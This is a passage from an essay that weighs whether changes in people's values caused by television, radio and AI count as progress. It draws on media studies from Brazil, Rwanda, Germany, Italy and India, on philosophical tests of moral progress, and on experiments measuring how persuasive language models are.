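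Viewers may also have told the interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. Banerjee and colleagues consider this risk moderate because the main lesson of the series was so clearly about HIV, and only about 8% of viewers named violence in relationships as a main theme. They also mention work, then unfinished, in which asking women and men indirectly about violence they had experienced gave similar results.

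Remembering the story seems to have mattered more than identifying with its characters. Men who said they had thought of Nii since watching accepted violence in about 40% fewer cases than other male viewers. Only 1.4% of men saw themselves as Nii, and the 9% of women who saw themselves as Malaika were no more or less tolerant of violence than other women. But people who already disliked violence may have been more struck by the beating, and so more likely to remember the story. The women's answers suggest this, because women who remembered the characters were also less tolerant of violence, even though the series had not changed women's attitudes on average.

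### Choosing values for other people

Most readers will welcome less tolerance of wife-beating in Nigeria and more trust in Rwanda, so they may not ask who decided that these people's values should change. In both countries an organisation chose the values and then commissioned a drama to spread them. Rwandan scriptwriters wrote *New Dawn*, but the lessons they included followed published psychological work on violence and trauma.

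Some of those lessons went against local custom. Rwandan society is hierarchical, and one of its proverbs advises a person in a weak position to "rest calmly and cross your arms". The drama contradicted that advice by rewarding characters who spoke up. But Rwandans traditionally celebrated intermarriage and cooperation between neighbours, and here the drama revived an older value. Paluck suggests that such campaigns succeed most when they strengthen ideas that already have some momentum, and that the programme may have encouraged listeners who were dissatisfied with the rule against dissent. A community usually holds some values that conflict with each other, and calling a drama's message "local values" hides the writers' choice of which ones to strengthen.

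A defender of edutainment can reply that every broadcaster promotes some way of life, and that deliberate promotion is easier to hold to account. Nobody at Globo announced a plan to lower the birth rate, so nobody could object to the plan, whereas a foundation that states its purpose invites objections. This is a good argument if the organisation states its purpose to the audience as well as to its funders. But it leaves out that deliberate campaigns, unlike the novelas, can run trials to find out what changes values and then do more of it. Paluck, for example, concludes from her results that it may be more fruitful to target social norms than personal beliefs.

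Telling the audience a broadcast's aim may make it less effective. In *New Dawn* the openly stated lessons changed almost nothing, and the effects came from the characters' example. In *Shuga* men changed their minds about a subject that few of them had recognised as a theme. If this pattern is general, organisations that want results have a reason to keep quiet about their aims, and an effective programme is more likely to influence people without their awareness. The evidence for the pattern is thin, however, because Paluck attributes the failure of the lessons to listeners' strong personal memories. A station could also announce at the start of a series that it hopes to reduce violence, without labelling every scene. Neither trial compared a drama with and without such an announcement.

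Consent is the hardest part of the problem. Paluck obtained informed consent from each participant, but described the study broadly as an effort to understand Rwandans' opinions about radio programmes. She had a sound reason, since a fuller description would have created expectations and spoiled the measurements. Still, agreeing to take part in research on radio is not the same as agreeing to a change in one's values. Outside the trial, *New Dawn* was broadcast nationally, and listeners could choose from three programmes on other stations at that hour. Someone who tunes in has agreed to listen, which gives her some protection, but she may not know the programme's purpose.

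A community might consent collectively, but someone would have to speak for it. The Rwandan government effectively prohibited open discussion of ethnicity, and of any history that departed from its own version, so official permission would be weak evidence of what villagers wanted. Local origin does not make a broadcast acceptable either, since the radio station that Rwandans most associate with the genocide was Rwandan and had the government's approval.

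### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began in 1993 as a talk station. It gradually added anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary to its programmes, and people came to regard it as an arm of the extremist Hutu government. In 1994 it encouraged discrimination and violence against Tutsi. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, the United Nations court that tried the leaders of the genocide, convicted the station's founders and found that radio had "set the stage".

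In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how many people the broadcasts drew into the killing by relating participation in the violence to whether a village could receive the station. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, or roughly 10% of the overall violence. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, and he estimates that these spillovers caused more militia violence than the direct effects did. Simply comparing villages with and without reception would therefore have understated the station's influence, because some of the violence it caused took place in villages without a signal. The British newspaper study faced the same difficulty when news of the trial spread by word of mouth.

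Danning questions whether RTLM caused listeners to take part at all. He summarised his critique in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a post on the website of FIRE, a US free-speech group. He argues that reception shows only who could have heard the station, and that researchers cannot treat it as a stand-in for listening unless they know the population's habits in detail from interviews and other qualitative work. Reception and listening can be only loosely connected. Ten years after the genocide, only 53% of Paluck's participants owned a radio, and most of the rest listened in groups with family and neighbours.

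If villages with and without a signal were otherwise alike, the estimate still measures the signal's effect, even if few people listened. A small audience would only mean that each listener had more influence or was more strongly affected. But if the audience was so small that an effect of this size is hard to believe, the estimate probably reflects some other difference between the villages.

In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2007), Straus examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and how perpetrators explained themselves in interviews. He rejects the conventional view that the station was a primary cause of the genocide and argues that its broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. His conclusion is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it may seem, since a cause of 10% of the violence is not a primary cause. *Rhetoric and Violence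 in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, points out that an average effect across villages cannot disprove the argument about context. Every village in the comparison was in the same country and the same war, under the same government, so the figure of 51,000 cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

It is also unclear how far RTLM changed values. Paluck cites research showing that the violence often did not reflect the killers' personal prejudices, and that authorities, peers and the media made killing seem appropriate and necessary. On this account, RTLM gave listeners an idea of what others like them were doing and expected of them, as *New Dawn* later did, though *New Dawn* tried to move people in the opposite direction. Paluck concludes that normative pressure through the media can either promote or restrain ethnic violence.

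### German radio under two governments

German radio went from opposing the Nazis to supporting them within a few years, while reaching much the same listeners. Between 1930 and 1933, the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, broadcast political news that favoured it and opposed the Nazis. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, found that the Nazis gained support more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and radio's effect reversed during the campaign for the last competitive election. An earlier version of the study, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, reports that one month of pro-Nazi broadcasts undid all of radio's anti-Nazi effect.

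The comparison relies on geographical differences in radio reception that the researchers treat as close to random. It concerns votes, which can shift without any change in values. The speed of the reversal suggests that radio had done little to firmly establish democratic values in the years before, since a voter who turns away from the Nazis because of the news and returns to them a month after the news changes has probably not acquired a new outlook.

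The later findings bear more directly on values. Radio helped the Nazis enrol party members while they were consolidating the dictatorship, and once they were in power it incited anti-Semitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that the effect of the propaganda depended on listeners' existing attitudes. It was strongest in places where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and it was negative in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low. The case therefore gives little support to the fear that a broadcaster, or a chatbot, can implant any value it likes in anyone.

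### Light entertainment in Italy

The Italian case involves entertainment television rather than a campaign or an ideology. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used these differences to study later voting. When Berlusconi first stood for election, in 1994, his party did better among people who had received the network early, and this advantage lasted through five elections.

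Political messages cannot easily explain this. According to a 2015 version of the paper by Durante and colleagues, the network showed only light entertainment before 1985, and the towns that received it before then later voted more for Berlusconi. The effect came from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. A child who was ten in 1984 was twenty at the 1994 election, and the researchers propose that people who watched as children grew up less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded, which left them more vulnerable to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric.

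Although the effect lasted a long time, the study still has the usual weakness of a staggered rollout. If some lasting difference attracted Mediaset to a town early, that difference could also explain why the town voted differently for twenty years. People can also disagree about what kind of harm the study found, if any. A supporter of Berlusconi will not regard votes for his party as damage. Fewer people would defend a loss of civic-mindedness, which is a change in values. Cognitive sophistication is an ability, so a decline in it is not a change in values.

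The lag matters for judging new media, however one interprets the votes. Anyone who checked Mediaset's 1983 broadcasts for political content would have found none, and a trial measuring their effect on viewers' opinions two weeks or eight months later might well have found nothing either. Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from studies of about that length.

### Two ways to pick the wrong precedent

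Someone who defends an AI-driven change in values by citing smaller families in Brazil, more equal attitudes in Indian villages and more open discussion in Rwanda has chosen only changes that people now approve of, which settles the conclusion in advance. In the same way, a doctor who judged a new drug by the drugs still on pharmacy shelves would conclude that new drugs are safe, because the dangerous ones have been withdrawn.

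Suppose that ten past broadcasts resemble a planned chatbot, and that people welcome the results of six and regret those of the other four. An advocate who picks only from the six will always find a favourable precedent. The full list supports only the weaker claim that such broadcasts have turned out well somewhat more often than badly, though comparing the four with the six could also show what set them apart. The advocate assumes that the chatbot shares the good outcome of the six, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. This error is easy to miss because each precedent may be a good one on its own.

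The opposite mistake is to compare AI only with propaganda. RTLM involved an intention to harm, a government that wanted the killing and a country at war, and none of these need be present when a chatbot helps a person think about whether to have children. The propaganda cases do not support the worst fears about propaganda, since Straus limits RTLM's effects to a setting of violence and Nazi broadcasts backfired in parts of Germany. RTLM relied on some of the same pressures as edutainment, but this is not a reason to reject edutainment, because condemning every use of perceived norms would mean condemning *New Dawn* too.

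Adding more cases helps, but published research is itself selective. Funders have reason to evaluate the dramas they may want to extend, and scholars have reason to study the broadcasts that preceded a catastrophe. Both give little attention to ordinary programmes that had little effect. So even a complete list of studied broadcasts probably overstates how often media change values and how dramatic the results are.

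A better method is to choose precedents by features that could be known before the outcome, such as who made the programme and what they wanted from it, whether the audience knew this, whether listeners could hear other voices, and whether they listened alone or with neighbours. A health ministry that instructs a chatbot to encourage smaller families has planned a change in other people's values, so its closest precedents are *New Dawn* and *Shuga*. Globo is a more distant precedent, however similar the message, because its writers had no such plan. A chatbot that argues for a position under secret instructions resembles a broadcaster that conceals its purpose, whether the position is good or bad.

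Globo and Mediaset are the obvious precedents for a commercial companion app designed only to keep its customers. Both were private networks that sold entertainment without preaching, and researchers used their staggered rollouts to trace their effects. Economists think Globo caused a modest share of Brazil's fall in fertility, which many people welcome, and that Mediaset made a generation of Italian viewers less civic-minded, which hardly anyone welcomes. Citing only Globo in defence of the app, or only Mediaset against it, prejudges the comparison.

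## Finding the test behind the word progress

Globo and Mediaset influenced their audiences in much the same way, yet people tend to welcome Globo's influence and regret Mediaset's. People therefore seem to judge such changes by their results. To check this, we need to look more closely at the four tests.

### Whether the new values are better

The outcome test fits the ordinary meaning of "progress", which is movement towards something better. The best argument for the test is that one person's values affect other people. A husband who thinks it is acceptable to hit his wife for misusing household money is a danger to her, however he came to think so. Someone who refused to compare values by their results could not even say that societies are better for having abandoned slavery.

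In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell keep such judgements but treat them as provisional. They reject any account on which progress is simply closer obedience to the moral rules we now accept, because earlier generations were sure of their rules and often wrong, and we share their biases. They think moral progress takes several forms, including better motives and better compliance with sound rules, and that any list of these forms is the best we can do for now.

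*The Evolution of Moral Progress* gives most attention to inclusiveness, a widening of the circle of those whose interests count. Gibbard notes in his review that the book treats wider concern as better for the most part, though perhaps not always. Inclusiveness helps to separate the media cases. If villagers in India really became less tolerant of wife-beating, women's pain came to count for more, which is a clear gain in inclusiveness. A fall in births is not such a gain by itself, but it would be if it came from a wider recognition that a woman may want a life other than raising many children.

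Buchanan and Powell also distinguish good changes from moral progress in a strong sense, which requires people to improve or use their moral capacities. If a failed harvest makes beer expensive and men beat their wives less because they drink less, the women are better off, but nobody's moral outlook has improved. Buchanan and Powell's account starts from results but also gives some weight to the means. Britain abolished slavery in its empire without bloodshed, while abolition in the United States came through a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. The two consider progress more commendable when it causes less moral harm, and they allow that an improvement that causes needless harm might, in an extreme case, not be progress at all.

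In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher presents morality as a tool that our ancestors invented because people's sympathy for one another is limited. On his view, societies make progress by changing their practices to overcome the problems that trouble them, rather than by moving towards a fixed goal. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. This makes the outcome test easier to apply, since we can recognise a problem without knowing what a perfect society would look like. But somebody has to decide what counts as a problem, and a Brazilian couple with eight children in 1960 may not have seen the size of their family as one. A reviewer of Kitcher's earlier book, *The Ethical Project*, asked whether it was a sleight of hand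 to let success at such tasks stand in for moral truth.

The main objection to the outcome test is that the judges already hold the new values. People who call Brazil's smaller families progress mostly live in societies where small families are normal, so a change towards their own way of life looks like an improvement to them. If large families had become more popular instead, the next generation would probably have called that progress. A society whose values merely drifted would therefore see its history as steady improvement, whichever way it had drifted.

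Judging progress by an ideal society is also difficult. Buchanan and Powell, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, argue that if the ideal is close to our present way of life, we can understand it well, but it probably contains our prejudices. If it is very different, we know too little about it to be confident that it would be good to live in.

The objection is especially strong when a change reorders old values. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024), distinguishes changes in how people understand a value from changes in its priority over other values. Brazilian viewers had presumably always cared about children, comfort and their own plans. If the novelas changed anything, it may have been how viewers ranked them. No society's ranking is obviously right, whereas hardly anyone needs a theory to decide whether to tolerate wife-beating.

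A defender of the outcome test has two replies. One is to judge the change by standards that people hold both before and after it. An Indian woman who thought a beating was sometimes justified presumably still disliked being hurt and wanted her daughters to be safe, so less beating is a gain by her own earlier standards. This reply is weaker for family size, because people with the older and newer outlooks disagree about how much a fourth child adds to a good life.

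The other reply, from Buchanan and Powell, is to examine the conditions in which people reached the judgement. They trust a judgement more if the people making it knew the facts, heard other views and did not profit from the arrangement under dispute. To show how inequality distorts moral judgement, they cite a letter quoted in Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. In it, an affectionate grandmother in pre-revolutionary France mentions a tax protest in the village next to her family's estate, and approves of breaking its leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others. By this reasoning, a husband's opinion about wife-beating deserves less weight than his wife's, since he benefits from the custom. Likewise, readers in rich countries should be wary of their own approval of smaller families among the poor until they have heard from the people concerned.

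### Whether people approve afterwards

The endorsement test leaves the ranking of values to the people who changed. A Brazilian mother who is glad she stopped at two children knows more about her life than an economist who approves or a priest who disapproves, and it would be condescending to ignore her. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes a version that does not require constant reflection. A person endorses a value if, on reflection, she would judge it worth pursuing. His example is a gifted geneticist and pianist who chooses cancer research over a musical career without ever comparing the two, but who could explain the choice if asked.

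However, the influence that changed people's values may also have produced their approval of the change. *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter by Jon Elster from a book first published in 1983, discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust, without their awareness, to what they can have. If a law then barred the fox from the vineyard, it would not complain, and a planner who counted only satisfied wants would see no loss. Elster argues that if people's wants adapted to anything, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction could not help a planner choose.

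The same goes for approval of a value change. People successfully converted by a cult will be grateful for their conversion, and so will people converted by a rival cult that teaches the opposite, so both changes pass the endorsement test. A change fails the test only if it was incomplete or had results that the people concerned did not expect.

In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) describes a related problem that arises even when nobody deceives or restricts anyone. She imagines that you can become a vampire, and that all your friends and relatives already have. They all say that it is wonderful, and that you cannot understand it until you try. They are sincere, but they are judging as vampires, and you have to decide as a human being. A more familiar case is someone who is content without children and learns from excellent research that people like her are much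 happier once they become parents. If she acts on that research, she gives up her current outlook for one she does not share, on the word of people who already have it.

Paul's *Whose Preferences?* discusses Mrs Black, who once wrote that she did not want doctors to prolong her life if she could no longer recognise her family. She now has dementia and can no longer recognise them, but she is content and wants life-prolonging treatment. Paul sees no further preference, beyond what she wanted then and what she wants now, that could settle the disagreement. Changes in what a population values are usually less drastic than dementia, but they can have the same structure. A woman in Minas Gerais who wanted six children at eighteen and is happy with two at forty gives honest evidence about what she wants at forty, but that doesn't show that she was wrong at eighteen.

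One way to improve the test is to consult both selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that a person facing such a change should treat herself as a collective of earlier and later selves with different values. Suppose that the woman at eighteen would rate a life with six children at 8 out of 10 and a life with two at 4, while at forty she would rate them at 3 and 9. If both selves count equally, the life with two children scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. If the younger self gets 70% of the weight, the life with six scores higher by the same margin. This method uses more of the evidence than asking only whether she approves afterwards, but the verdict depends on the weights, and neither self is neutral enough to set them.

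Colburn's solution is to add a second condition, independence. Endorsement counts only if the person's reflection is free from influences that stop her from deciding for herself. One such influence is covert influence, which explains why someone holds a value only as long as she is unaware of it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. They think they want it simply because it is appealing. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason to want it or come to see the desire as alien. Colburn says something similar about a person brainwashed by a cult. She will say that she has seen the light, but anyone else explaining her conversion will disregard this.

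This improves the endorsement test but also makes it a different test. If we have to know how a person came to approve before we can count her approval, the result depends in large part on that process.

The problem of adapted wants also affects the values that people held before the change. Kitcher says a community has false consciousness when its morality reserves some ways of living for one group and at least some of those excluded accept the exclusion. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (Lane, 2023) links this to adaptive preference. A village woman who says that a wife deserves a beating for neglecting the children may have adapted to a marriage she cannot leave. So a critic of television who appeals to people's contentment with their old values relies on the same weak evidence as a defender who appeals to their contentment with the new ones.

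### Whether people steered the change

Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on making AI systems serve human purposes, thinks it is confusing to ask whether a change in values is good in itself, because the change alters the standard a person would use to answer. She therefore looks at how the change came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, she compares three people who come to love jazz.

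Daniel fell asleep at a jazz concert, but he suspects that his friend, who loves the music, hears something in it that he is missing. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommender system, which chooses the videos each user sees, keeps suggesting films about the joys of jazz. Within weeks Finley is reading books about it and going to concerts.

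Most people will find Daniel's change acceptable and Elsa's objectionable. All three end up with the same love of jazz, so that love cannot explain the difference. Ammann explains it by how much each person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. He had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one based on a partial sense of something good that he could not yet fully appreciate. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but after that the cult exploited her weaknesses in ways that undermined her ability to leave.

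Finley's case falls between the two. The company built the system mainly to make money, not to broaden anyone's horizons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect and change course. But watching videos is very different from being coerced with drugs. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she leaves open the possibility that legitimacy comes in degrees.

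The best argument for the process test is this comparison between people who end up with the same value. It explains why we object to brainwashing even when we like the values it produces. The test also doesn't require ranking values, so it avoids the objection that the judges already hold the new values.

The main objection is that hardly any of our values would pass a strict version of the test. Children don't direct their upbringing and can't stop it, yet few people think every value they learned from their parents is illegitimate. Ammann sees the difficulty and plans to check her account against parenting and education. Adults seldom steer changes in their values either, because these usually happen in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. A smile, a coffee or a dinner with an acquaintance doesn't transform anyone,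 but after decades together two people may see the world very differently. A soap opera that runs for months is similar, since each episode is easy to skip and no single one changes a viewer's idea of a family.

The test also rules out some changes that nearly everyone would want. Ammann acknowledges that her test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She thinks we should accept this loss, because giving up the requirement would risk much worse.

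Kitcher's account may also belong under the process test. Lane borrows the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between two kinds of procedure. The first is a more or less reliable way of reaching a just result that we could recognise independently, as a criminal trial is meant to be. The second makes its result just, as a fair lottery makes whoever wins the rightful winner. Lane reads Kitcher as applying the second idea to progress. In Kitcher's ideal conversation, everyone affected by a problem takes part, knows the relevant facts, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. A change is progressive if the participants in such a conversation would approve it and the approval would last through all later conversations.

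On this reading, the media cases do badly. Globo's viewers did not discuss family size on equal terms with its scriptwriters, and the Victorian newspapers that reported the contraception trial printed their correspondents' arguments for readers who mostly had no say in them. Citizens' assemblies, or deliberative polls in which a random sample of people discuss an issue at length, come much closer to an ideal conversation. But even an ideal conversation might miss a problem. If women accept that certain lives are not for them, nobody complains, and sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher proposes that societies review such restrictions from time to time, even when nobody has challenged them.

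### Whether the society could still change its mind

The argument for the control test begins with John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is good and right. We should therefore act on our best understanding while protecting everyone's freedom to revise it. A society that can notice and correct a bad change does not have to judge every change correctly at the start. Buchanan and Powell come close to this when they name two conditions that reduce the risk of overlooking serious injustice: marginalised people must be able to speak and be taken seriously, and society must tolerate people who try out very different ways of living.

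Free choices can add up to a loss of control. Suppose the families of a remote valley gradually stop going to a weekly evening of storytelling because they prefer television. Each family chooses freely and could switch the set off. Twenty years later the storytellers have died and nobody knows the stories, so the valley could not revive the evening even if every family wanted to.

One worry about the test is that the wrong people may have control. In an Indian village where cable television had made women less tolerant of beatings, the husbands might notice the change, complain and have the cable cut off. The village would then have noticed, contested and reversed the change, but this would not be a good outcome. The test is only as good as the way power is shared among those who exercise control.

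It also seems wrong to want every change to be easy to reverse. Countries write bans on slavery into their constitutions to make them hard to undo. A constitution makes reversal slow and public, but people can still argue about what it contains. So being open to challenge seems to matter more than being easy to undo.

### Globo under the four tests

Globo is a useful case because its features support different judgments. It had a near-monopoly when most Brazilian households first got a television. It never announced any aim concerning family size and, as far as anyone knows, had none. Its viewers had no part in writing the stories, but many people approve of the result.

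Globo does fairly well by the outcome test, but less clearly than its reputation suggests. The evidence covers only births, and the estimated effect is a small share of the national fall. Nobody measured whether having fewer children made the women happier, healthier or freer, so anyone who calls the change progress is assuming that it did. That assumption is plausible for a woman who had wanted to stop but lacked the confidence or the example, and less so for one who learned from television that large families were old-fashioned. It is also unclear whether this was moral progress in Buchanan and Powell's strong sense. The scriptwriters kept the families small for the convenience of the plot, so any use of moral capacities must have come from the viewers, as they thought about the characters and talked to each other.

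The endorsement test gives no result, because the census did not record anyone's opinion of the change. Most of the women concerned would probably say they were content, but for the reasons Paul and Elster give, this would do little to settle whether the change was progress.

The viewers resemble Finley under the process test. They turned the set on for pleasure, not to find a new view of the family, and the network had a commercial interest in keeping them watching. They could switch off, but in the 1970s many had little else to watch. The result under Ammann's criterion is therefore mixed, though the viewers were certainly closer to Daniel than to Elsa.

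Colburn's idea of covert influence makes the verdict a little more favourable. Influence is covert in his sense if it would stop working once people knew about it, so Globo's was not covert merely because it was unannounced. A viewer who learned that the heroines had few children because large families complicate a plot could still find the heroines' lives attractive. Knowing how the influence worked would not spoil it, whereas it might in the cinema, though we can't be sure because nobody tried telling the viewers.

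Globo does worst on the control test. The military government that supported its growth was not answerable to voters. While contraceptive advertising was banned, people could see small families on television every evening, but nobody could advertise the means of having one. Brazilians could hardly contest an influence on their birth rate that economists did not measure until decades later. Still, the change did not trap anyone. Rival networks appeared, civilian rule returned in 1985, and couples remained free to have as many children as they liked.

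### What the praise rests on

These verdicts let us test whether people praise Globo mainly for the result. If they judged by the process, they would think about as well of Mediaset, which also offered viewers unannounced influence along with light entertainment, but they think worse of it. Mediaset's viewers in 1983 were in much the same position as Globo's, since its owner had no party then and only later went into politics and gained votes. If people judged by control, they would condemn Globo's growth under a dictatorship, but that appears mostly as background in the literature on fertility.

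A thought experiment supports the same reading. Suppose novelas had been full of cheerful families with seven children, and births had risen by as much as they actually fell. The broadcasts would have reached the same viewers, who could still have switched them off. But because the result was different, most people who now call Globo's effect progress would surely stop doing so, and some who now regret it would start calling it progress.

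China's one-child policy also reduced births, but through fines and, in many cases, forced abortions and sterilisations. People who think smaller families are good rarely describe this as progress. This fits Buchanan and Powell's remark that needless moral costs can, in an extreme case, disqualify an improvement. People seem to apply a minimum standard to the process, which force plainly fails and commercial entertainment passes, and then judge whatever passes by its result.

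If the praise for Globo depends mostly on smaller families being good, anyone who makes the parity argument for an AI-driven change by citing Globo must show separately that the new values are good. Once they have shown that, they hardly need the precedent, except as evidence that people don't object merely because a commercial medium has changed what a population values.

She might fairly reply that the minimum standard is useful, since an AI system that entertains or informs people without force or fraud also meets it. But the standard is very low, and people may have accepted it for television because they had not thought about what a stronger influence could do. Some critics of the mass media thought it was always too lenient, even for television and radio.

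### Critics who did not call it progress

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who had fled to the United States, attacked commercial entertainment in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947). They called the companies that produced films, radio and magazines on a standard pattern the culture industry. In their view, the industry also produced the wants it satisfied, so its popularity did not justify it. Elster raised the same objection to the endorsement test decades later. They also contrasted the telephone, on which each person can still speak for himself, with radio, which turns everyone into a listener to the same programmes. They argued that consumers might see through an advertisement and still feel compelled to buy the product, so knowing about an influence was not enough to escape it.

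The evidence on media effects only partly supports such a bleak picture. Nazi radio backfired in some places and *Shuga* influenced men but not women, so broadcasters cannot simply shape audiences as they wish. Horkheimer and Adorno also do not explain how an ordinary listener could show that her taste was really her own, and without that explanation their criticism applies equally to every popular pleasure. Even so, pointing out that viewers enjoyed the programmes does not answer their complaint.

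Herbert Schiller, an American communications scholar, was concerned with who controlled the media of poorer countries. In *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976) he described cultural imperialism as a process in which a country's ruling groups are attracted, pressured or bribed into shaping its institutions to fit the values of a dominant foreign power. This control objection concerns whole societies. It partly fits Globo, a commercial broadcaster on a familiar foreign model that showed prosperous city life to poor rural viewers. But Globo's novelas were Brazilian, whereas its rival SBT relied heavily on imports. Foreign origin is also a poor test of bad values, since the Catholic ideal of the large family came to Brazil with the Portuguese.

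Neil Postman, an American critic of education and media, objected to television's form rather than its plots. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he argued that television turns everything it covers into entertainment, including news, religion and politics, so that a public used to it loses the habit of following a long argument. He didn't mind programmes that were frankly junk, and thought television most dangerous when it tried to be serious. On that view the novelas are harmless in themselves and an educational drama such as *New Dawn* deserves more suspicion, which reverses the usual ranking. Postman feared that a society would lose its ability to discuss its own direction, which it needs in order to pass the control test. Durante and colleagues' suggestion that early viewers of Mediaset grew up less cognitively sophisticated would support his view, though one country's voting records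 cannot establish so general a claim.

The economist Robin Hanson is the most direct critic of the favourable verdict on smaller families. In recent essays on what he calls cultural drift, he argues that cultures used to stay adapted to their conditions because there were many of them, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Now, he says, a few very large cultures share much the same values, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of their mistakes, so their values can quickly change in harmful directions with nothing to correct them. He regards low fertility as the clearest symptom, and expects that groups that keep having many children, such as the Amish, could eventually replace societies that do not.

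Hanson uses an outcome test with an unusual standard, whether a culture can sustain itself. This standard comes from neither the old values nor the new ones, which gives him an advantage over people who simply compare the two. It should also interest someone who cares about sexual equality, since equality will not last long if its supporters leave no successors. But a culture can sustain itself by cruelty, as slave-owning societies did for centuries. Buchanan and Powell reject accounts that reduce moral progress to serving some function, because such accounts cannot explain important kinds of progress. Hanson's argument is better as a warning about what a favourable verdict may have left out than as a complete test. It also has only limited force against Globo, because television played a modest part in Brazil's falling birth rate.

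### Preventing a change can also be wrong

Even if influence on this scale is hard to justify, Ammann doesn't think leaving people's values alone is safer. In her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she says designers of AI systems should avoid both illegitimately changing people's values and preventing legitimate changes.

A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them, such as Daniel's interest in jazz, would take away part of their power to shape their own lives. Ammann adds an argument in the spirit of Rawls that people designing a society without knowing their own position in it would want everyone to be free to develop their values, since they might need that freedom themselves. Most of us also want this freedom for ourselves, so it is hard to justify denying it to others.

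Several of the media cases began with an attempt to block an influence. The Victorian prosecutors of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant tried to keep a book about contraception from readers whose minds it might have changed. Brazil's ban on contraceptive advertising kept information from couples who might have used it. Someone who had kept cable television out of rural India to protect village values would also have protected the acceptance of wife-beating, including among women who had never heard anyone question it. These cases don't show that every influence should be allowed, but blocking one is also a decision about other people's values, so it needs a justification too.

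Prevention need not involve a ban. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, Ammann describes how people can lose sight of a rich value when they replace it with a simple measure. Students who pursue high grades pay less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which grades capture badly, and may eventually stop noticing that anything is missing. She worries that AI systems will make this worse because they pursue a stated goal so effectively. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities, but a program that ranks applicants by the existing criteria will pass that candidate over.

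Her last example is a man called George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant recommends only what suits his current tastes, it leaves his values unchanged, and he loses chances to discover that he might care about something else. Such an assistant probably would not have suggested that Daniel go to a second jazz concert after he slept through part of the first.

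## Comparing how the influence works: personalization and conversation

AI seems to differ from television in two ways. It can personalize a message using what it knows about the recipient, and it can hold a conversation. An assistant that suggests hobbies to George can draw on what it has stored about him, and he can reply that he hated the last suggestion. Globo's scriptwriters knew nothing about any particular viewer, and no viewer could interrupt a novela. If either difference affects whether a value change is acceptable, the parity argument fails at premise 3.

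Researchers have tested how much personalization and conversation each add to AI's influence, mostly on political opinions. These opinions mix values with beliefs, and the experiments seldom separate the two, so the results are better evidence of how AI influences people than of whether it changes their values.

### What knowing the person adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults talked with language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue, with 19 models and 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with the model, and then rated their agreement again. Their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of people who had no such conversation.

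The researchers tried personalization in three ways. In one, the model received the participant's first rating and written explanation of it. In another, they trained the model on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine facts about them, such as age and party. In the third, a second model used the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade. Overall, personalization added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added more than one point.

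Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a much larger effect. Their 900 participants each spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent was told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it. If a participant had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement with that person, the chance with GPT-4 would be about 64%. Without the information, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human opponent, and having the information did not measurably help human opponents.

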